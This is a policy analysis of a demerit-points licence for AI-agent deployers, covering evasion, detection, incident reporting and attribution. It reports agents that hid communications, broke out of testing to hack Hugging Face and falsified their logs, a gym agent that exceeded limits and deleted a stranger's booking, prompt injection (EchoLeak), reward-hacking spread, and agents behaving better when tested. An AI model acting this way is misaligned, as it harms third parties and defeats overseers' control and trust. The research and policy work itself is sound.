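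The most extreme version of this is to relabel who the operator is. If the company gave every building manager a login and a contract naming the manager as the operator, it would spread the same 100 breaches over two hundred deployers, and almost none of them would reach the threshold. A software firm might need only new terms of service to do this, but a haulier would have to lease out its trucks and sort out who insures them.

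A company that deploys AI agents could also escape its points by moving abroad, because it can run an agent for Texan customers from almost anywhere. Most hauliers don't have that option, since a truck that delivers in Texas has to be in Texas. New South Wales faced a similar problem with foreign licences. NSW Government's *Driving with an overseas licence in NSW from 1 July 2023* explains that temporary visa holders who have lived in the state for six months count as unlicensed if they keep driving on an overseas licence. Switching to a local licence puts them in the state's database. A licence for deployers could likewise depend on where the agent's customers are rather than where the company is based. Enforcing that against a company with no local staff or property would be difficult, though the regulator might be able to act through local banks or customers.

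Using contractors probably gives software firms the smallest advantage over hauliers, who can subcontract too. But a contractor can take on the points without anyone lying, whereas a driver who names a stranger has made a false statement about who was driving. A contractor that holds the licence and switches the agents on may legally be their operator, even if the client decides what they do and how much they may spend. It could serve several clients until it was suspended and then close, much as one licence in New South Wales took on 1,500 points.

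### Do penalties for false nomination work?

In New South Wales, a driver can be fined up to $11,000 for a false nomination. Whether that is enough depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure also sends the points back to the driver, a false nomination is worth the risk when

chance of exposure < L ÷ (L + F)

where L is what the suspension would cost her and F is the fine for lying. This leaves out the seller's fee, which is small.

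Suppose that three months without a licence would cost a delivery driver $5,000. If being caught means an $11,000 fine and the points returning to her licence, she should stop cheating once the chance of exposure passes 31%. If the points stayed with the nominee, the threshold would be 45%. Checking border records could expose nearly every nominee who wasn't in the country, so even a modest fine would be enough to deter drivers from naming them, but the check wouldn't expose a willing seller who lives in Sydney.

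Companies look much harder to deter from making false nominations. The bill's maximum penalty for falsely disputing a nomination is $22,000 if the vehicle belongs to a company. For a deployer whose licence is worth $10 million, that fine would deter a false nomination only if the chance of exposure were above 99.8%. If the chance were only 25%, the fine would have to be $30 million. But points are most useful where the law caps fines low, so a regulator that needs points may not be able to impose such a fine. A legislature might ease the problem by agreeing to much higher fines for deliberate lies than for careless breaches.

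New South Wales also gives a company a second fine if it doesn't name the driver of its vehicle, according to Revenue NSW's *Fail to nominate fine factsheet* (2026). Repeated failures can lead to court penalties of up to $22,000, and the transport agency can suspend the vehicle's registration. A company with poor records has to show that it seriously tried to find out who was driving. A regulator of deployers could adopt that rule so that a company couldn't avoid points by claiming not to know who had been running its agents.

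### Who or what should the points follow?

A regulator could counter splitting by adding up the points of all companies under the same control. The five vending subsidiaries would then have 30 points between them, the same as the undivided company. This works only as well as the regulator can tell who controls each company. An owner can hide control by putting shares in a relative's name, and an investor with stakes in dozens of deployers might control none of them.

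Points could also go to individual managers, who would keep them when they changed employers. A person is harder to duplicate than a company, and managers would have a reason to refuse unsafe work. EU fisheries law similarly gives points to captains as well as licence holders. But deployers might appoint a manager who had no real authority, just to take the points. To prevent this, the points would have to go to whoever set the agent's permissions and budget, and companies would have a reason to leave unclear who that was. Careful managers might also avoid jobs in which one bad model update could end their careers.

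Attaching points to an asset works well for fishing vessels, whose points pass to the buyer, because a fishing business can't easily replace a vessel. It works badly for software, because a deployer can copy an agent, change a few lines of its instructions and call it a new product, and the regulator would struggle to say whether it was the same agent. Points would be harder to escape if they were attached to something the deployer can't copy, such as its customer contracts or its account with a payment company. If someone bought the vending company's two hundred contracts, the points would come with them and lower the price.

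Checks at registration would support all of these rules, and GAO's two conditions would suit deployers well. A regulator could compare a new applicant's directors, bank details and customers with those of existing licence holders, and look more closely if the matching holder had many points or a recent suspension. A match should lead to an investigation. Refusing every matched applicant would be too harsh, because 82% of the trucking firms with signs of re-registration had no severe crash. It would also miss most of the dangerous newcomers. GAO puts the number of new applicants at tens of thousands a year, and even if there were only 20,000, its crash rates imply that about 85% of the newcomers involved in severe crashes showed no sign of a previous identity.

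## How would a regulator learn that an AI agent had caused an incident?

A regulator could hear about an incident from the deployer, a victim, another company or a whistleblower. It could also find one by inspecting an agent's logs or testing the agent. Current laws hardly cover deployers and rely mainly on reports from companies that develop AI models. But in the best-documented incident so far, the developer took more than a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

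### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet.

The first signs came two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had found they could leave each other notes in a shared service that supplied them with software. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a security test and found the message board, but decided they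 didn't need to stop the test.

On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI cut off their access, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, although the managers handling the problem didn't yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

A day later, agents were back on the internet and had rebuilt their message board. They were working on very hard test questions and guessed Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that people had left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on 41 of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in didn't improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it.

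The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes an investigation by the research institute METR, which found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on.

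On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems. This break-in had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

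The victim had therefore detected the attack but didn't know who was behind it, and OpenAI hadn't looked at the evidence it had. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the two companies might have taken much longer to work out that the agents were responsible.

In updates to its first announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), OpenAI said its agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

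A licence for deployers might not have covered any of these incidents. OpenAI ran the agents under its own authority, so it was arguably their deployer as well as their developer. But a licence designed for agents that buy stock or answer customers would probably exclude a laboratory's internal tests.

### Who has to report incidents now?

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

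| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | The model's developer | The same list, plus serious cybersecurity breaches on the Commission's reading | "Without undue delay" |
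| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |

Only the first of these gives deployers a role. A deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must inform the provider and then the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the main duty still falls on the provider, whose deadline starts once it knows of the incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

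The European Commission's guidance page gives August 2026 as the start date for this duty. But the duty depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has since postponed, so it seems to have no practical effect yet.

None of these laws would require the vending company from the earlier example to report that its agent had charged customers twice. Selling snacks is unlikely to count as a high-risk use, and the company doesn't develop models. Other laws may cover some incidents. If the agent leaked customers' personal data, for instance, EU data protection law would normally give the company 72 hours to notify the authorities. But a points scheme that covered ordinary breaches would need its own reporting rule.

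### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most powerful models, about the Hugging Face incident, but lawyers doubt that it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, point out that the EU wrote its definition of a serious incident for complete AI systems and never adapted it to the models inside them. Serious harm to property is the only part of the definition that plausibly fits, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The agents took data and credentials but didn't damage anything physical.

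Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches also count. But the guidelines aren't binding, and their wording leaves some doubt about whether they cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

It is also unclear whether the Act applied to the models involved. It generally covers models on the EU market, but the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, on 9 July, after the incident had begun. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable if the Act is read in light of its purpose, and that the report would also cover the prototype because Sol was involved.

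A company that preferred the literal reading could have reported nothing. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, including some that tried to steal users' credentials.

California's SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face incident either, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Losing control of a model counts as an incident under the law only if it kills or injures someone. Another category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* argues that developers can't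 judge that risk with any confidence.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An executive order now directs a state agency to recommend amendments. The Institute for Law & AI wants developers to report certain events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not they cause harm. A points tariff would also work better with events like these, because an inspector can establish whether they happened without estimating how dangerous they were.

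### Victims and whistleblowers

Victims notice harm that a deployer has missed or does not want to report. If the vending company's agent charges people twice, some will see the second charge on their bank statements and complain. The payment company might notice sooner, because it can see complaints from all two hundred buildings.

But victims can only report harm they notice. Someone who pays ten cents too much for a drink probably won't check, and a job applicant whom an agent rejects unfairly may have no way to find out. Even a victim who notices the harm may not know that an agent caused it or whose agent it was. Hugging Face has expert security staff and couldn't tell, so most people would do worse unless agents carried some kind of identifier. Victims would therefore report large, obvious losses more often than small ones that affect many people.

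Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models involved. But researchers are less likely to study a vending company's agent than one from a famous laboratory.

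Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides. A team at OpenAI saw the message board and the forbidden internet access about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. Someone on that team could have warned a regulator, though they may not have thought what they saw was serious enough to report.

The law gives whistleblowers uneven protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects. The final text covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not protect the vending company's staff. EU rules are broader and protect workers and contractors at any company who report breaches of the AI Act. In a small company, however, only one or two people may know how the agents behave, so managers could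 easily guess who had spoken to the regulator.

Few people are likely to risk their jobs over a missing log or a duplicate payment, so whistleblowers would uncover only a small share of ordinary breaches. They matter more when a company covers up something serious, because a cover-up usually needs several people to stay silent.

### Could logs work like a speed camera?

A speed camera doesn't need a victim or the driver's cooperation. Automatic checks on an agent's logs come closest to this.

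An inspector who read 10,000 of the vending company's million sales records by hand, chosen at random, would find on average one of its 100 breaches, worth three demerit points. Software could search all million records for payments above the limit that nobody had approved, and find every case in the logs. The detection probability could then approach 100%, far higher than any other channel could offer.

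This works only for rules that software can check, such as a payment limit, and not for judgements such as whether an agent gave a customer misleading advice. Automated monitors also miss some misconduct, so a clean result wouldn't prove that an agent had behaved well.

Agent logs also differ from camera evidence because the deployer usually keeps them and could delete or alter them, whereas the state owns the camera. Agents can interfere with records too. According to Bastians and Herbosch, some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity during the Hugging Face incident. The tachograph, the sealed device that records a lorry driver's hours, may be a better model. It sits in the driver's own cab but is built to make tampering difficult. For agents, a payment company or cloud provider could keep a second copy of the records, which an inspector could compare with the deployer's.

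Inspectors could also miss breaches because the logs had been deleted. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. If a regulator visited each deployer once every three years, as US inspectors do with compliant air polluters, six months of logs would cover only a sixth of the time since the last visit, and there would be no record of earlier breaches. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that occasional checks aren't enough to oversee agents effectively. Continuous access to the logs would solve both problems, but it would also give the regulator a lot of confidential information about companies and their customers.

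European regulators already have some of the powers they would need. National market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The AI Office can demand documents from model developers and fine those that give incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

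After the summer's incidents, the AI Office used this power on OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers say the AI Act's exemption for research may put such testing beyond the office's reach. Staffing also limits the office. The unit responsible had 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August, according to The Next Web, and there are far more deployers than developers of frontier models.

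### Testing agents before they cause harm

Logs record what an agent has already done. A regulator could also give an agent tasks that are easier to complete by breaking the rules, and watch what it does.

Tests like these could reveal bad conduct before it harms anyone. OpenAI's staff found the message board during a security test two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but they let the test continue. If a regulator ran the same scenarios on many models, it could compare how often each one cheated and start its inspections with the deployers of the models that cheated most.

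The results wouldn't justify giving a deployer points, though, because they would describe only the model. A deployer is responsible for the whole setup, including spending limits, human approval and access to other systems. A company could use a model that often cheats and still catch its mistakes, or use a better model carelessly. Test scenarios also don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, and an agent may behave better if it recognises a test.

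A regulator could test the deployer's own setup instead, for example by sending an undercover customer to persuade the vending agent to make an illegal sale. If the agent agreed, that would be much closer to a proven breach. But a short test can easily miss rare failures. An agent that cheats in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing a hundred runs without cheating.

Tests can also cause incidents, as one did when the agents being tested attacked Hugging Face. A regulator that tested agents on dangerous tasks would need to isolate them better than OpenAI did.

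### Why points discourage honest reports

Most breaches would still reach the regulator soonest if deployers reported them. But a points scheme gives deployers a reason not to.

Suppose that reporting a breach brings two points, while hiding it brings ten if the regulator finds out. If p is the chance of discovery, hiding costs 10p points on average. Reporting pays only if

10p > 2, or p > 20%

At a 10% chance of discovery, hiding an incident adds only one point on average, so a deployer that cared only about points would not report it. To make reporting the better choice, the regulator could raise the penalty for concealment above 20 points or cut the penalty for reporting below one. It could also improve detection, which would make the scheme's effect less likely to fade.

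The average hides a worse problem. With a threshold of 13 points, what matters to a deployer is whether the next points trigger a suspension:

| Points already on the licence | If it reports | If it hides the breach and is caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | No suspension | No suspension |
| 3 to 10 | No suspension | Suspension |
| 11 or 12 | Suspension | Suspension |

A deployer with 11 points is certain to lose its licence if it reports an incident, but will probably keep it if it stays silent. The companies with the worst records would therefore have the least reason to report. Longer suspensions for higher totals would help a little. Under the suspension bands in New South Wales, reporting would take this deployer to 13 points and a three-month suspension, while getting caught would take it to 21 points and five months. If it cared only about the length of the suspension, it would do better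 to report once the chance of discovery exceeded 60%.

Frequent minor breaches cause another problem. If the vending company reported all 100 of its breaches, it would get 200 points, when seven reports would be enough for a suspension. A company that barely monitored its agents would have little to report and might keep its licence for years.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to stop companies from choosing not to look for them. A scheme for deployers could require the same procedures and give points for poor monitoring. It could also treat many breaches with the same cause as one report, so that a company that found and fixed a fault wouldn't lose its licence because it had recorded every breach.

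### What pilots get for reporting

US aviation deals with this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace, for instance, can send NASA a report within ten days. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

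If the FAA discovers the breach some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection applies only if the breach was unintentional and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no other violation on record in the previous five years.

By the earlier calculation, a pilot benefits from reporting however small the chance of discovery, because reporting carries no penalty. Pilots who risk suspension gain the most from reporting, whereas deployers with 11 points would gain the most from staying silent.

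EU law currently gives AI companies much less protection. Reporting a serious incident doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but a regulator could still punish the breach behind it. Bastians and Herbosch suggest a safe harbour like aviation's, or a milder version in which the AI Office would presume good faith from companies that report all their incidents.

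Copying the pilots' rules wouldn't work for deployers. A company rarely intends its agent to break a rule, so almost every breach would count as unintentional. The protection would have to depend on the company's precautions instead, such as whether it had set a spending limit and checked the logs. The five-year condition would be too strict, since a large deployer with many agents could use up its protection within weeks.

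A regulator also couldn't use anonymous reports to put points on anyone's licence. The reports would help it see which failures were common and which rules to write next, but it would still need logs and inspections to find out which deployers were careless. It may be best for a separate body to collect reports of minor breaches and near misses in confidence, while the licensing authority penalises breaches that it finds itself. Confidentiality would have to exclude serious harm, as it excludes accidents in aviation, because victims need to know whom to hold responsible.

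## Which organisation should receive the points?

When a car is caught speeding, the authorities can use its number plate to find the owner and, unless the owner lies, the one person who was driving. That driver could see the speedometer, and nobody else could have slowed the car down.

Attributing an incident to an organisation means establishing which agent acted, who controlled it, and whose failure caused the harm. On the road, the same person is usually the answer to all three questions, but with AI agents the answers can differ. In an Australian case a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, it is still hard to say who deserved the points, even though the agent's owner came forward himself.

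### The gym booking

On 10 August 2026, ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI agent to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent got round the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked if it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed the person in first place as a test, and reported that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. It couldn't put the other person back when Andrew asked it to.

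The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software never checked whether a cancelled booking belonged to the person cancelling it.

The evidence for this story is thin. The published retellings rely on Andrew's account and on the agent's messages to him, and agents sometimes misreport what they have done. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, which made many readers sceptical. Information Age quotes neither the gym nor the company behind the booking software. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, published a notice that cites ABC News as its source.

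The retellings also differ on whether Andrew asked the agent to move him up the list. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he did. In the version from AUSCERT (2026), an Australian cyber security response team, he asked only whether it could. He bears more of the responsibility if he gave an instruction than if he asked a question.

### The chain behind the agent

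Several parties could have prevented the cancellation:

| Party | In the gym case | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic, whose Claude model the agent reportedly used | Train the model to refuse to exploit security flaws |
| Agent builder | Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, the software that turned the model into an agent | Make the agent ask before it changes other people's data |
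| Deployer | Andrew | Restrict the agent's access, or approve its actions |
| Tool supplier | The booking software company | Check who owns a booking before cancelling it |
| User | Andrew again | Word the request more carefully |

In other cases the chain also includes agents that belong to somebody else, such as a supplier's sales agent.

Public records may identify only one of these parties. *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, has the model's name in its headline but not the name of the software that lacked the check.

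Andrew is a private individual, so a licence for organisations wouldn't cover him. The case is more useful if we suppose that a concierge company runs the agent and Andrew is one of its customers. The company is then the deployer, and he is only the user.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody in such a chain sees the whole of it. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular purpose are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that deploys the agent knows its own business best, but it may never learn about a weakness further up the chain, because a supplier may keep it confidential or not know about it. Some weaknesses appear only when two suppliers' products are used together. This seems to be what happened in the gym case. The missing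 check probably did little harm while only people used the booking system, and the agent's persistence would have done no harm on a system that had the check.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. They argue that requiring developers to disclose information to companies further down the chain, as the AI Act does, doesn't solve it.

### What an agent's identity can prove

The agent was presumably using Andrew's account, so the booking software's records would lead to him. They might not show whether he or a program had cancelled the stranger's place. An identifier sent with each of the agent's requests would distinguish them from Andrew's own.

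Companies can already identify agents with products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which let a system check which agent is connecting and what it may access. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that these checks can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent, or whether anyone validly authorised it to act.

Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would tie every agent to at least one identified legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. Each registered agent would also have machine-readable legal terms, and software would check the agent's actions against those terms while it worked. Organisations would admit only registered agents. A points scheme could use such a register because each entry would name a person or company that could receive the points. Blycha and colleagues list testing the design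 in practice among their open questions.

An unregistered agent, unlike a car without a number plate, stands out only if the system it contacts checks for registration. A booking system that didn't check who owned a booking seems unlikely to do that. Blycha and colleagues believe people in most organisations already use agents without approval, and nobody would have registered those agents.

Even a register that everyone used would show only which agent's credentials came with a request and who had registered that agent. Someone could have stolen the credentials, just as a criminal can put a copied number plate on another car. The registered company may also have handed control to a contractor. To establish who controlled the agent, a regulator would need other evidence, such as who set its permissions, paid for it and could switch it off.

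Agents can also recruit other agents to help with a task, as Reed and colleagues note. The agent that did the damage might then belong to a company the deployer has never heard of. The register would identify that company, but it would not show whether the deployer should have allowed its agent to recruit unknown agents.

### Finding out whose failure it was

The best guide to the evidence about causes comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and sort causes into three kinds:

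- system factors, such as flaws in the model's training or in the software around it
- contextual factors, such as an unclear request or an insecure tool
- cognitive errors, in which the agent misses something, misunderstands it, decides badly or carries out a decision badly

These can all contribute to the same incident. In the gym case, the missing check was a contextual factor. The agent's decision to test the flaw on a real person was a cognitive error, a label for its behaviour that doesn't imply it thinks as people do. That error may have come from a system factor, such as training that rewarded finishing the task above all else.

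An investigator would need records from several companies to separate these causes:

| Record | What it could show | Who would probably hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | Whether Andrew gave an instruction or asked a question | The concierge company and, for a time, Anthropic |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the agent treated the booking as someone else's | The same two companies |
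| Version and change records | Whether a recent update had altered the agent's behaviour | Anthropic and the agent builder |
| The booking system's records | What the waiting list looked like before and after | The booking software company |

Some of these records don't last long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept requests and replies for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it normally kept nothing. If a regulator heard about the gym from a customer's complaint six weeks later, only the concierge company might still have a copy of the records.

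The records can also leave the cause unclear, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what led to its actions. Outsiders have even less evidence. For example, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

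Some cases need less investigation. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could reasonably infer fault from that alone. Fault seems almost as clear when an AI agent cancels a stranger's booking. But the inference shows only that something in the chain failed, not whether the failure was the deployer's or the software supplier's.

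### Strict responsibility or fault?

Suppose the tariff sets four points for cancelling a stranger's booking. Under strict responsibility, the concierge company receives the points once the regulator proves that its agent cancelled the booking, and the flaw in the booking software is no excuse.

Data protection authorities in Europe already take a similar position. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for what it does with the output.

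The main objection to strict responsibility is that it penalises companies for things they neither knew about nor controlled. One reply is that a deployer can choose its suppliers and require them by contract to cover its losses. That works better for fines than for points, since a supplier can reimburse a fine but can't take over the deployer's points. A small concierge company would also have little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI laboratory.

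Under a fault rule, the regulator would also have to prove that the company had been careless. The Australian Signals Directorate advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and approve what they do, particularly when their actions could affect other users. Booking a gym class looks like a low-risk task, so the company's choice of task was reasonable, but letting the agent cancel bookings without approval was probably unreasonable. The case against the company would be stronger if it knew that the agent had already bypassed the booking limit and did nothing.

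The choice of model could matter too. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories would usually refuse to do this. If he is right, a company that used an older model to save money might be at fault. But he also said nobody had specified which Claude model Andrew was using.

A fault rule depends heavily on what a deployer could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite the view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. Blycha and colleagues reply that the law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and that published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions. Their argument seems stronger after the summer of 2026. A deployer should have expected that its agent might break a rule to finish a task, even if it did not expect the agent to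 remove a stranger from a waiting list.

### A due diligence defence

A compromise is to give the deployer the points unless it proves that it took proper precautions. The concierge company might show that it had tested the agent on a dummy booking site, blocked it from changing other people's bookings and kept full logs. If the agent had still found a way round the block, the company would get no points.

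This differs from a fault rule mainly in who loses when evidence is missing. In an invented example of 100 proven incidents, the deployer was careless in 50 and careful in the other 50. Complete records survive for 40% of each group, and they always show whether the deployer was careful.

| Rule | Careless deployers that get points | Careful deployers that get points |
|---|---|---|
| Strict responsibility | 50 | 50 |
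| Fault | 20 | 0 |
| Due diligence defence | 50 | 30 |

Careful deployers still benefit under strict responsibility, because they should have fewer incidents. Under the fault rule, 30 careless deployers avoid points because nobody can prove what they did, so a company has a reason to keep poor records. The due diligence defence reverses that incentive. If deployers responded by keeping complete records in 90% of cases, only five of the careful ones would get points.

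Strict rules may turn into something like this anyway. Reed and colleagues studied the EU's AI Act and the regulation of online platforms, personal data and financial services. The rules on personal data and on UK financial services look absolute, since a company must achieve a set outcome and in theory its reason for failing is irrelevant. But regulators publish guidance, and a company that followed it may only have to put things right for the future. Regulators mainly require a system for managing risk. Such a system can reduce failures but not eliminate them, so a regulator struggles to justify a severe penalty for an isolated one. The resulting standard is "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but some way short of absolute.

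Their evidence for this drift is the wording of rules and enforcement policies, not a count of cases. Microsoft funded the research, and it sells AI agents, so it has an interest in how regulators treat them. The explanation is still plausible, and Spain's reluctance to give points to fishing vessels fits it.

Points might slow the drift, because a regulator that wouldn't fine a company millions for one failure might still give it four points. But the regulator would probably become reluctant again when the next four points meant a suspension. It would be better to write the defence into the rules and list the precautions that count, so that inspectors don't invent their own exceptions for companies close to suspension.

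### Sharing the points

The booking software company seems to deserve much of the blame in the gym case, since one check would have prevented the cancellation. Reed and colleagues think that the business using the AI should remain primarily responsible, but that regulators should also consider what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. A regulator could do this by dividing the four points between the business and its suppliers.

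Dividing the points among organisations would weaken the threat to the deployer. If the suspension threshold were 13 points, a concierge company that received all the points for each four-point incident would be suspended after the fourth. If it shared them equally with three suppliers, it would be suspended only after 13 incidents.

The suppliers' shares of the points would also be hard to apply. The booking software company runs no agents in this example, so it has no licence to put points on. A developer might hold a licence for its own agents, but a share of every customer's incidents would soon take it past any threshold suitable for a concierge company.

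EU fisheries law gives points to both the licence holder and the captain, which avoids dilution. A regulator of deployers could likewise give the concierge company the full four points, unless the company proved due diligence, and penalise the software supplier under separate rules. This would keep some pressure on both companies but would require two investigations instead of one.

### Agents that work in teams

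These rules become harder to apply when several agents produce the harm together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

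In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it would miss sick patients. Across all five models, the single agents' software scored 24 points higher. After adjusting for whether any agent had tested the software, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to four points. The explanation held up less well on a second task, a news recommender,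 where only one model's results consistently showed these behaviours accounting for part of the gap.

Each coding agent had mostly stayed within the task the manager gave it. If the eight agents had belonged to eight deployers, each company could have argued that its agent did its job. A fault rule might then give nobody points for the missed patients, and so could a rule with a due diligence defence, if the defence looked only at each agent's part.

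One remedy is to make a single deployer answerable for the whole result, as a main contractor often is on a building site. The experiment gives this some support. The teams did much better when the manager made one coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change the others' work. The improvement was most reliable when the manager also wrote a safety document for everyone. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help.

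But all the agents in the study ran on Claude models and worked towards a shared goal. Separate companies might not let an outsider's agent change their work. A lead deployer without that power would get points for failures it couldn't fix, so the contract would have to give it that authority.

### When one deployer's agent copies another's

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way that their instructions forbade. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted by the system, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. By these figures, about 90 of every 94 cheats by agents that saw the accepted cheat wouldn't have happened without it.

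The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary business.

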